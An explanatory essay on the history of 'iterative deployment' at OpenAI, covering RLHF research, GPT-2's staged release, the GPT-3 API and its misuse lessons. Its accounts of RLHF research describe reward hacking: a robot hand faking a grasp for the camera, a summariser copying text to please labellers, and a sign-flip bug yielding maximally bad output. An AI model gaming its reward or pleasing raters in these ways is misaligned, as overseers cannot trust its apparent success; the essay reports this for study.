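# Iterative deployment at OpenAI and Anthropic: the reasons given before and after ChatGPT

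## What iterative deployment means and how a reason can be dated

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems and using what is learned from each release to make the next one safer. The phrase is most closely associated with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, later defended its own releases on similar grounds. Both companies hold that they can learn things about safety from real use that they cannot learn from research alone. OpenAI was still making this argument in November 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the DealBook Summit that facing reality was the only way the company knew to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report.

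OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as "the latest step in OpenAI's iterative deployment" of AI systems, and said that lessons from earlier releases had shaped its safeguards. VentureBeat's launch-day report, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, quotes this description, so it was not added later. OpenAI therefore presented ChatGPT as the continuation of an existing practice. The obvious suspicion is that the company released a product because it wanted customers, and found a safety reason afterwards. Deciding between these explanations requires looking at what OpenAI and Anthropic wrote before November 2022 and how they acted on it, and asking how much a written reason can prove.

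### Base models, human feedback and APIs

A language model is a program that predicts text. Engineers train it on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting its internal numbers until it gives a high probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. A model with only this training is called a base model. It is good at continuing a document, which is different from answering a person.

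A base model given the question "Can I mix bleach and vinegar to clean the bath?" may well continue with another, such as "Can I use ammonia on grout?", because many web pages list such questions together. It may also cheerfully answer yes, because people have written that too. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute such responses to the training objective, since predicting the next word on a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

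OpenAI tried to close that gap in a model called InstructGPT by using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it used nearly the same method for ChatGPT. RLHF has three steps.

It begins with demonstrations, which are good answers that paid contractors write to a range of prompts. For the bleach question, a contractor might write, "No. Together they give off chlorine gas, which can injure your lungs. Use one, and rinse it away completely before you use the other." Engineers then train the base model further on these demonstrations, and it starts to answer prompts instead of continuing them. Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 prompts for this step.

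Next comes the reward model. The model from the demonstration step generates several answers to one prompt and a person ranks them. Say answer A is the short warning above, answer B puts the same warning at the end of three paragraphs on the history of vinegar, and answer C recommends the mixture. The person ranks them A, B, C. From thousands of such rankings engineers train a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual training rule converts the gap between two of these numbers into a predicted probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

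P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison. If C scores −2, A has a 98 per cent chance of beating it. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the human rankings as closely as possible.

The last step is optimisation. The language model generates answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model replaces human raters at this step, which makes the method affordable but also fragile, because optimising too hard for the score produces odd answers that the reward model overrates. Engineers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. They can also collect fresh rankings of the improved model's answers and repeat the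 process.

The result is a model whose answers a particular set of people would rate highly. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and described their model as fitting the stated preferences of those contractors and the researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values. A rater who knew no chemistry and found answer C friendlier would have trained the reward model to favour it. A release could, in principle, help show whether training on the judgements of a few dozen people still works when many strangers bring their own questions.

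Most of the releases at issue went through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside programmers use a model while its weights, the numbers that training produced, stay on the company's servers. A customer's software sends text and gets text back, an interface OpenAI (2020) described as "text in, text out" when it announced its first API that June. Since every request passes through the company's machines, the company can watch for abuse, change the model, or cut a customer off. It can't do any of this with copies of a model whose weights it has published. With notice, an API provider can also keep what customers type. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their training prompts from people who were trying out earlier models on OpenAI's API, so by 2022 releases were already supplying data for RLHF.

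### The reasons a company can give

"We released it for safety" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

A company may want to learn about misuse, meaning what people with bad intentions do with a model. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had prepared mainly for political influence campaigns and then encountered, among other things, spam for dubious medical products. A company may also want to learn whether its alignment methods work, meaning whether they get a model to behave as people intend. These two aims are easy to confuse, but learning how users behave doesn't necessarily show whether the model is aligned. OpenAI could have learned a great deal about spammers from a base model with no human-feedback training, but it would have learned nothing about whether RLHF works.

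The learning rationale is the claim that a release is justified because real use reveals safety problems and tests remedies. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, published after ChatGPT, states this most plainly: "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab."

The adaptation rationale is that society needs time to adjust to AI in small steps, so the steps should come early and often. Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that society has to contend with each successive level of capability, and that this takes time. Society can adapt without the company learning anything. For example, schools could adjust to essay-writing software even if OpenAI never read its logs. Close monitoring by the company also does not guarantee that anyone outside it has had time to adjust.

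Another reason is that the developer can withdraw access. Strictly, this is a reason to choose one form of release over another, since a company that releases nothing has nothing to withdraw. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of precautions for general-purpose AI, recommends starting with a few selected customers on a hosted API, where the developer can update or shut down every instance if problems appear. The developer keeps this control only while the weights remain private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

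The last rationale is commercial: revenue pays for research and keeps the company at the frontier. This need not be cynical, because if safety research requires access to the most advanced models, which are very expensive to train, then revenue indirectly supports that research. But the same reasoning would justify releasing almost anything that sells.

A single release can serve all of these. On the page announcing its API, OpenAI said it was selling a product because it needed funds and wanted to see what challenges arise in real use. The page was revised in September 2020, but it already gave both reasons in June, when VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported them. In a later comment to the NTIA, a US government agency, OpenAI said it had "several motivations" for the same decision. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) likewise describes GPT-4's release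 as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning.

So evidence of a commercial motive does not by itself refute a safety motive. A doctor may say she took a hospital post for both the salary and the patients, and we couldn't tell from her payslip whether she was telling the truth about the patients. When the same decision would serve both revenue and learning, the decision doesn't show which one motivated it. If revenue alone would have been enough, the safety reason may have been sincere and still have made no difference. The most useful cases are those where the two motives would lead to different decisions, such as turning away a paying customer, holding back a launch, or spending money on monitoring that no customer asked for.

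### Tests for a reason held in advance

People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about when the company came to believe in iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) says the company used to hold what amounts to a discontinuous view, in which advanced AI arrives in a sudden jump and lessons from earlier systems may not carry over. It gives this view as the background to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, the 2019 language model that the company at first declined to release in full. It says OpenAI adopted iterative deployment because it had moved to a continuous view, in which AI advances in many small steps and lessons from each carry over to the next. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead who took part in the discussions about GPT-2, objected that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it (Fortune, 2025). A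 year later, Altman wrote that the worry over GPT-2 had been misplaced but had led the company to discover the strategy.

All three are recollections made six or seven years later by parties with a stake in the answer. Documents from the time are better evidence. If a company held a reason in advance, those documents should contain traces of it that would be missing if the reason were an afterthought.

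One is a date showing that the reason was written down before the decision it is supposed to explain. A launch post does not quite qualify, since the decision to launch comes before the announcement. The same document can come after one release and before another. OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* on 3 March 2022, looking back on nearly two years of API access, so the post is only after-the-fact evidence of why OpenAI opened the API. But it was published almost nine months before ChatGPT was released.

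The reason should also have specified what the company hoped to learn, since "We will learn from use" is true of every product. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment because nobody can predict its effects. It is therefore fair to object that a company can't list the surprises in advance, but experimenters generally state their question and leave the result open. A company can do the same by asking, for example, which kinds of abuse are most common or whether a filter catches them.

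There also have to be arrangements for collecting the lessons and using them. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, a 2015 paper in the same tradition, holds that without close monitoring "nothing will be learned" about a technology's effects. In March 2022 OpenAI listed arrangements of this kind: small initial user groups, pilots of new uses and retrospective reviews of incidents. The same standard applies to staged release, in which a developer puts out smaller or more restricted versions first. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. That release would not have met the standard if nobody had used the time between stages for monitoring and research on potential harms, which is what that time is for, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

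The most telling trace of a reason is a release that the company changed or delayed because of it. OpenAI at least allowed for such a change in August 2019, when it wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it planned to release the largest version within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the version already out could change the plan. If neither condition is met, the reason supports releasing on schedule, so an unchanged plan counts against the company only if there was evidence for holding back. A delay also proves little on its own, because companies are late for many reasons.

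These traces are not equally strong evidence. Publishing a flattering reason early costs almost nothing, and a shrewd company might do it as cover. Paying people to read incident reports costs money, and postponing a product that customers want can cost a lot.

Even if a company passed on every count, that would not show what its leaders privately wanted. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* reports that in 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an email that sharing all of the company's research was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Outsiders could read such messages only in 2024, through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. Researchers can't count on lawsuits like this one, and the messages that come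 out are those the two sides found useful to their case.

OpenAI's March 2022 post says that the InstructGPT models "were not originally motivated by commercial considerations". Outsiders can check this claim about private motives only indirectly. Ouyang and colleagues described their work as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, which is consistent with the claim. Developers overwhelmingly preferred the resulting models to the base ones, which would be equally consistent with a commercial motive. Motives could also differ within OpenAI. The first of the post's eight signatories was Brundage, who three years later accused the company of rewriting its history. The policy staff could sincerely believe the reasons they published for a release while the executives who set the launch date acted on others.

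## Human-feedback research and the staged release of GPT-2, 2017 to 2019

The documents begin in 2017, when OpenAI had no product and so no customers to learn from. That June, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, published an experiment whose method was later developed into the one used to train ChatGPT.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, starts from a problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and repeats those that earn a reward. Someone has to write the rule that assigns the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. One of the paper's examples is a robot that scrambles eggs. An engineer could write a rough rule based on the robot's sensors, but the robot might then satisfy the rule without doing what the engineer wanted. The paper connects this difficulty to the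 worry that AI systems will pursue objectives that don't match human values. OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), says more bluntly that getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to "undesirable and even dangerous behavior". Christiano explained his motives more fully in 2023, but the 2017 publications already gave safety as a reason for the work.

Their solution was to have a person watch two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. These choices trained a reward model, which guided the program while the person kept judging new clips. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed. The program beat ordinary reinforcement learning at Enduro, a driving game, but never got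 past the first level of Q*bert.

The researchers also tried tasks for which no score existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The OpenAI team also spent two hours writing a reward rule for the backflip by hand, and it produced a clumsier flip.

A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture to help the judges see depth. In Pong, when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the program learns. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's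 account of the same work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that understanding such flaws is crucial to avoiding failures.

This is close to the later argument for learning from use, since feedback gathered early doesn't cover the situations a system encounters later. But the feedback came from contractors and the researchers, and the remedy was to ask them for more feedback.

### From backflips to language

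Two years later, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried the method on text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They described the work as important for both capability and safety. For safety, they expected that people would need language to tell AI systems what they value. The accompanying post, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the aim as moving safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans".

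Hired labellers read four candidate texts and chose the best. Training on 5,000 of these choices was enough for the simpler tasks, which were to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred the trained model's text to plain GPT-2's in 88 per cent of cases for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description.

Summarising was harder. After training on 60,000 choices by labellers, the model had mostly learned to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time with news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of the Reddit posts and 84 per cent of the news articles, though the researchers thought the human summaries were better. The researchers' instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying,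 and a labeller in a hurry can quickly check whether a sentence was copied. The researchers judged 29 of 30 of the model's news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from plain GPT-2.

By September 2019, OpenAI had found, without a public release, a clear case of RLHF producing what its raters rewarded instead of what its designers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues recognised that they could easily have missed it. They wrote that having the same labellers train and evaluate a model was "perilous", because high marks would show only that the model had learned to please them.

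### The sign error

The same paper contains a stranger accident. During training, the model was supposed to maximise a score of the form

r − βd

where r is the reward model's rating of a text and βd is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, here the original GPT-2. The penalty keeps the text readable.

While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the whole score, r − βd, and also the sign of the drift penalty within it. The two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, so training in effect maximised −r − βd. This trained the model to produce the text that people would rate lowest, while still keeping it in fluent English. If only the whole score had flipped, to −r + βd, training would have rewarded drifting away from ordinary English, and the bug would have been easy to notice because the output would have turned to gibberish.

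The task was to write cheerful continuations. The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it, however cheerful. The model therefore soon learned to write only such text, "regardless of how innocuous the starting point was". The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". A reward model that has learned what people dislike can guide a system towards it as well as away from it. The paper suggests a mechanism like the "Andon cord" in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt a training run that was going wrong. The lesson concerned supervision inside the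 laboratory, and labellers were best placed to apply it.

Neither paper proposes public release as a way to learn. Christiano and colleagues wanted to make feedback cheaper and extend it to more tasks. Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect labels in batches, which makes quality easier to check, and to ask labellers less ambiguous questions. They published code, some of the labels and trained copies of the smallest GPT-2, but didn't suggest studying how people used them. They came closest when they remarked that the goal of a dialogue is hard to define without the human participant, which is a short step from wanting real users. The papers' silence is weak evidence that the researchers hadn't considered the idea, because research papers rarely discuss release strategy, and in 2017 there was little to release beyond a program that played Atari.

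### What the Charter said about release

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018 and introduced it as the strategy it had refined over the previous two years. The Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI committed itself to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other developers to adopt it. It worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it said it would stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also held that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. This is the half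 of the commercial rationale about staying at the frontier. OpenAI didn't mention revenue, though it did expect to need "substantial resources".

OpenAI said it was publishing most of its research but expected to publish less in the future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

The Charter does not say that OpenAI would learn about safety by letting people use its systems. It mentions deployment once, in a promise to use any influence over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit, and the only change in release policy that OpenAI foresaw was publishing less. When Altman called iterative deployment a "long-held strategy" in 2026, he can't have been dating it to this document. The omission is less surprising given that OpenAI still described its work as "developing new AI technologies, not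 commercial products" in March 2019, when it created a company that could take investors' money.

### GPT-2 in four stages

By then OpenAI had acted on its expectation that it would publish less. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which it had trained on eight million web pages, but withheld the full version. GPT-2 was a base model, so its release could test a way of releasing models but not RLHF.

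OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI released only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions, calling the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and saying it was not sure it was right. It knew that others could reproduce the model, but expected the delay to give AI researchers more time to discuss the implications. It promised to return to the subject in six months.

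Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the next day that academics working on language had reacted largely negatively, and that some said OpenAI was after publicity. But The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defends the decision on the ground that researchers have to consider how people might misuse what they release.

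The February announcement doesn't mention releasing the larger versions later. OpenAI used the term "staged release" in an update it added in May, which said the purpose was to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and "evaluate the impacts of release after each stage". MIT Technology Review described this as a revised stance. Yet by November OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan", and its later comment to the NTIA used the May definition, introduced with "as we wrote at the time", to explain how it had approached GPT-2 from the outset. OpenAI may well have discussed stages internally in February, but it published its reason for them between the first and second of the four stages. This timing matters to the 2025 dispute over what GPT-2 showed.

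| Date in 2019 | Version released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

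The last date comes from Synced (2019), a technology news site that covered the final release the same day. Early documents give slightly different sizes for the three smaller versions, but the models are the same.

### What OpenAI and its partners found

Between stages, OpenAI gave four outside groups access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's news articles, and the Middlebury Institute's terrorism research centre studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied the detection of its output. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the terms. Partners reported to OpenAI every four weeks and submitted manuscripts to it 30 days before sending them to a publisher. Safety was the only ground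 on which OpenAI could refuse permission to publish.

That still leaves a lot of control with the company whose product is being examined. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, recommends letting a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly because outside auditors might otherwise seem to risk losing access if they published unflattering findings.

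Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain first tested articles that a person had selected from GPT-2's output. In one group of readers, 72 per cent found them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. The researchers then automated the selection and asked readers to rate the articles' credibility out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers noticed factual errors but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

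In August OpenAI estimated that a usable detector of machine-written text would have to be between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent accurate, while existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. In November its own best detector was about 95 per cent accurate on text from the full model. If a detector were wrong about 5 per cent of posts of either kind, then on a site with a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, it would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 posts by people. OpenAI said that platforms would also need human judgement and metadata, such as how fast an account posts.

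The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. The extra training also made the text harder for an existing detector to identify as machine-written. But the detector almost never mislabeled human writing, so even a few flagged texts from one source would justify suspicion.

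OpenAI's staff meanwhile watched public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues report that some people discussed misusing GPT-2, though most of them didn't understand the technology well, and there was less such talk by mid-May. They found no evidence that anyone was writing code to do it. They acknowledged that this proved little, because well-funded groups are hard to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. OpenAI also had no logs of how people used the smaller versions, because it had published their weights.

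### Holding back and learning from use

During these nine months, OpenAI held back the largest model while it looked for possible harm, and it released smaller ones and watched what people did with them. It could learn from both, but only watching how people used a model required releasing one.

Most of the lessons came from withholding GPT-2. Kreps and McCain could have run their surveys, the Middlebury group could have trained its propaganda models, and OpenAI could have built its detector even if no version had ever become public. OpenAI learned from public release that people used the model for tasks such as completing code and correcting grammar, and that visible misuse was rare. These observations influenced its decisions. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that staging let them "use findings from smaller models to inform the actions taken with larger ones", and in August OpenAI said it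 would consider how people used the 774-million-parameter version before releasing the next.

A form of the learning rationale was therefore in print by August 2019, though it was narrower than the later one. OpenAI had built all four versions of GPT-2 by February, so what it learned from releasing the first three could affect only when or whether it released the fourth, not how safe that model was. Iterative deployment in the full sense requires that developers can still change the next model.

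Solaiman and colleagues also cited public adaptation as a reason for the delay, which they hoped had given people time to get used to a world in which it is wise to "mistrust everything they read a little more".

Staging also affected how OpenAI interpreted its evidence. In August, in the same post that released the 774-million version, it said that the Cornell results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it said that newer Cornell scores made it more inclined to release the full model, because that model's 6.91 was barely higher than the 774-million version's 6.72. The full model scored 0.84 points above the 355-million version, a gap more than four times as large, but because the 774-million version was already out, OpenAI considered only the last 0.19. This is reasonable to a point, since a release can only be blamed for the harm it adds, but it also means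 that each stage made the next easier to justify, however large the total increase.

OpenAI also justified the final release on the grounds that other developers had published larger models since August, so withholding GPT-2 offered less and less protection. It said it had still continued with its plan in order to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process", and that publishing the model would help people working on detection. In August it had said that a partner's findings could change the plan, but it had never said how serious they would have to be. The Middlebury result was arguably such a finding, though it showed what extremists could do, not that any were doing it.

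Ziegler and colleagues published their paper on human feedback in September, between the third and fourth stages of GPT-2's release. Two of them, Jeff Wu and Alec Radford, also signed the report on that release. Neither document proposed releasing a model trained on human feedback to find out whether the training still worked when strangers used the model.

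## OpenAI's first API and the reasons given for it, 2020 to March 2022

After GPT-2, OpenAI trained GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. It didn't publish the weights. On 11 June 2020, it announced that outside developers could apply to use GPT-3 through an API, its first commercial product. The API let OpenAI monitor use and cut off abusers, which it couldn't do with GPT-2, but the company also stood to earn money from each request.

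GPT-3 was a base model, so OpenAI could learn about misuse from its customers, but not about whether RLHF worked. OpenAI told customers that they could train a model further on feedback from users or labellers, but presented this as a way to improve performance on specific tasks, not as a safety measure.

### Money first, then learning

In a list of questions and answers below the announcement, OpenAI explained why it was selling a product. The first reason it gave was that commercial products were one way to secure "enough funding to succeed". It then said that deploying powerful AI safely would be "hard to get right", and that it would work closely with its partners to see what problems came up. It said this would help it understand "how deploying future AI systems will go" and what it had to do to make those systems safe.

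OpenAI's reference to future systems gave the API a broader purpose than the staged release of GPT-2, which could inform only decisions about a model that already existed. Learning from one system how to make later ones safe is the central idea of iterative deployment, though OpenAI didn't yet use the phrase.

OpenAI also gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the weights. First, selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so expensive to run that few organisations except large companies could have benefited from the weights, but smaller ones could afford an API. Third, an API would make it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI couldn't predict what people would do with the models, so it thought it "inherently safer" to widen access over time than to publish a model it could never take back.

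VentureBeat cited estimates that GPT-3 needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory and had cost more than $12 million to train. Despite this expense, OpenAI could have published the weights and offered an API as well, so the cost of running GPT-3 was no reason to withhold them. The other reasons, revenue and control over misuse, both favoured withholding the weights.

OpenAI put funding at the top of both lists, which it probably would not have done if it were trying to pass off a commercial decision as a safety measure. Altman was also open about the commercial motive on launch day. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, quotes him borrowing a line from Walt Disney, "we make money to make more movies." Altman added that selling software would help OpenAI understand how useful its technology was. Any company with a new product would want to learn that, and it is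 different from learning about safety.

TNW's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the test version was free for two months. OpenAI therefore started gathering experience before it started charging. Software companies often offer free test versions simply to attract customers.

### What OpenAI changed in September 2020

OpenAI was already giving its safety reasons when it launched the API, although the announcement now on its website dates from 18 September 2020, three months later. Press reports from the time quote them. ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’* quotes the whole passage about learning from partners, and VentureBeat quotes the argument about responding to misuse. Hern (2020), in *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI to release text tool it called dangerous*, quotes OpenAI's warning that it would cut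 off harmful uses. The article also quotes its reason for starting with a private beta (a trial open only to selected users), which was that it couldn't anticipate every consequence of the technology. A copy of the announcement posted on a blog on 31 July gives the same reasons in the same order and the same words.

In September OpenAI rewrote its account of the API's controls. In July it said that it had individually vetted beta users while it learned more about the API's "implications and limitations", and that it expected to refine its list of banned uses as it gained experience. By September it required a review of every application before launch, and it had extended the grounds for termination to cover products with too few safeguards against abuse by their own users. It had also dropped a sentence admitting that its models could cause harm "in ways that we haven't thought of yet".

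These changes are consistent with OpenAI having learned from the first three months, but a company would also need them to move from a few selected partners to a larger number of paying customers it didn't know.

Outside researchers had less opportunity to learn. By September, tens of thousands of people had applied to study the models through OpenAI's academic programme, and the company was starting with what it called a very limited number of them. It already had some results from three institutions, including the Middlebury Institute, which had studied extremist uses of GPT-2.

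### Reviewing customers and limiting open-ended uses

OpenAI used a review form, which it later retired, to ask each developer how long the application's inputs and outputs could be and what safeguards the application had, such as filters, rate limits or human checks. Developers also had to supply a video showing how the application handled irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or further questions.

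The reviewers paid particular attention to how open-ended an application was. A tool that writes at length about anything is more open-ended than one that turns a list of a kettle's features into a short product description, and OpenAI considered open-ended tools especially easy to misuse. Its guidelines therefore banned tools that wrote more than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), or about two sentences, on a topic of the user's choice.

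OpenAI did not apply the limit to everyone. In *Content Completer requirements library*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one developer reported getting 147 tokens from a rival writing tool, ShortlyAI, by typing in a random idea. OpenAI replied that some products had older approvals and others belonged to selected partners who were helping it develop the guidelines. In another thread, *Conversion.ai is not following api guidelines for generating text*, a developer complained that such exceptions were anti-competitive. OpenAI had to exempt someone to find out whether the limit did any good, but developers on the forum could not tell whether an exemption was an experiment or a favour to an established customer.

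In September 2021 OpenAI withdrew access from the developer Jason Rohrer, shutting down Samantha, a chatbot he had built on GPT-3. One man had used Rohrer's technology to simulate conversations with his dead fiancée. According to Futurism, Rohrer believed OpenAI was afraid that a chatbot might tell people to kill themselves or how to vote, and he called this "a hyper-moral stance". NDTV reported that he urged other developers to stop using the API. Enforcing its rules therefore brought OpenAI bad publicity, although it presumably lost little revenue.

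### AI Dungeon

OpenAI had been more lenient with a better-known customer. Latitude, a start-up in Utah, had launched AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-2, in December 2019. Players typed what their character did, and the model wrote what happened next. OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 and promoted the game in its marketing. OpenAI required most customers to use filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

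According to OpenAI, a new monitoring system revealed in April 2021 that some players were getting AI Dungeon to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI demanded immediate action. Latitude hurriedly introduced a filter, and players complained that it flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". OpenAI then made Latitude use OpenAI's filters. But in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says that it became aware of the stories in early 2021 and raised the matter with OpenAI.

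OpenAI could have known about the problem sooner, regardless of who noticed it first, because players had been posting online since the game's early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. OpenAI still gave Latitude a more capable model with fewer restrictions than most customers had, and didn't intervene for about nine months.

Steven Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020 to manage product safety. In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, he said that OpenAI at the time prohibited certain uses but had no content policy, and that its filter was "really, really inaccurate". One of his first projects was to adjust the filter's thresholds.

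Once OpenAI had a working monitor, the API provided the promised control. OpenAI could see the problem and force a customer to act, which it couldn't have done if Latitude had still been running its own copy of GPT-2. OpenAI also banned erotic uses after months of debate, partly because it lacked the tools to manage them safely, according to DT Next's *Moral hazard*, an edited reprint of an essay that Adler wrote for the New York Times. In November 2021, OpenAI (2021) publicly gave a similar reason, saying that its system could not reliably tell harmful adult content from acceptable content.

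Adler writes that the model sometimes started the sexual scenes itself, so misuse did not explain all of the trouble. Wired reports that players complained that this happened, for instance, when they tried to mount a dragon. A filter can block such text, but stopping the model from producing it means changing how the model responds, which is what RLHF is for.

### The lessons of March 2022

In the November 2021 post, OpenAI also announced the end of the API's waiting list, which it credited to its progress with safeguards. On 3 March 2022 it published a longer account, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which said that deploying its models had taught it much more about safety and misuse than it could have learned from research. This was OpenAI's fullest statement before ChatGPT of the argument that deployment helps it learn about misuse.

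Its main example concerns influence operations, which are organised campaigns to sway opinion by deception. In past campaigns people had written long misleading articles by hand, and OpenAI expected them to start using a language model instead. It therefore designed its guidelines and detection tools around threats such as misleading political content, and limited the length of the text customers could generate.

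OpenAI then detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some were producing spam for dubious medical products and others were role-playing racist fantasies. A length limit does little against either, because a spam advertisement can easily fit into 30 tokens and a role-player can keep asking for the next line.

OpenAI ran a pilot in which a small number of customers could generate longer texts, and found that length limits had little effect on how often people broke its policies. It came to believe that short posts that spread misleading content, or increase engagement with it, might be a greater risk than long articles.

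OpenAI learned from use here, because it set length limits based on a prediction, tried going without them and changed its mind. But it published no figures for violations with and without the limits, and didn't explain how it had counted violations. The customers in the pilot also knew that OpenAI was watching them and that they could lose their access. Their good behaviour suggests that length limits were pointless for customers like them, but it is weak evidence of what a propagandist would do with unlimited text. The result could still be right, but it was also convenient for OpenAI, which charged by the token and had customers who disliked the limits, and that is another reason to want the figures.

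The March 2022 post also concedes that OpenAI had anticipated some of the misuse, though not how common it would be. In February 2019, OpenAI had listed spam and faked social media posts among its fears about GPT-2, and in June 2020 it named spam as a reason for cutting off access. By February 2021 it had made clear that it did not allow tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025).

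Much of what OpenAI learned was therefore how often people did things it had already anticipated. This information helps a company with only a handful of reviewers decide what they should look for, and it is hard to get without releasing the model. Researchers in a laboratory can easily show that a model will write an advert for a fake cure, but they can't measure how many people will ask for one.

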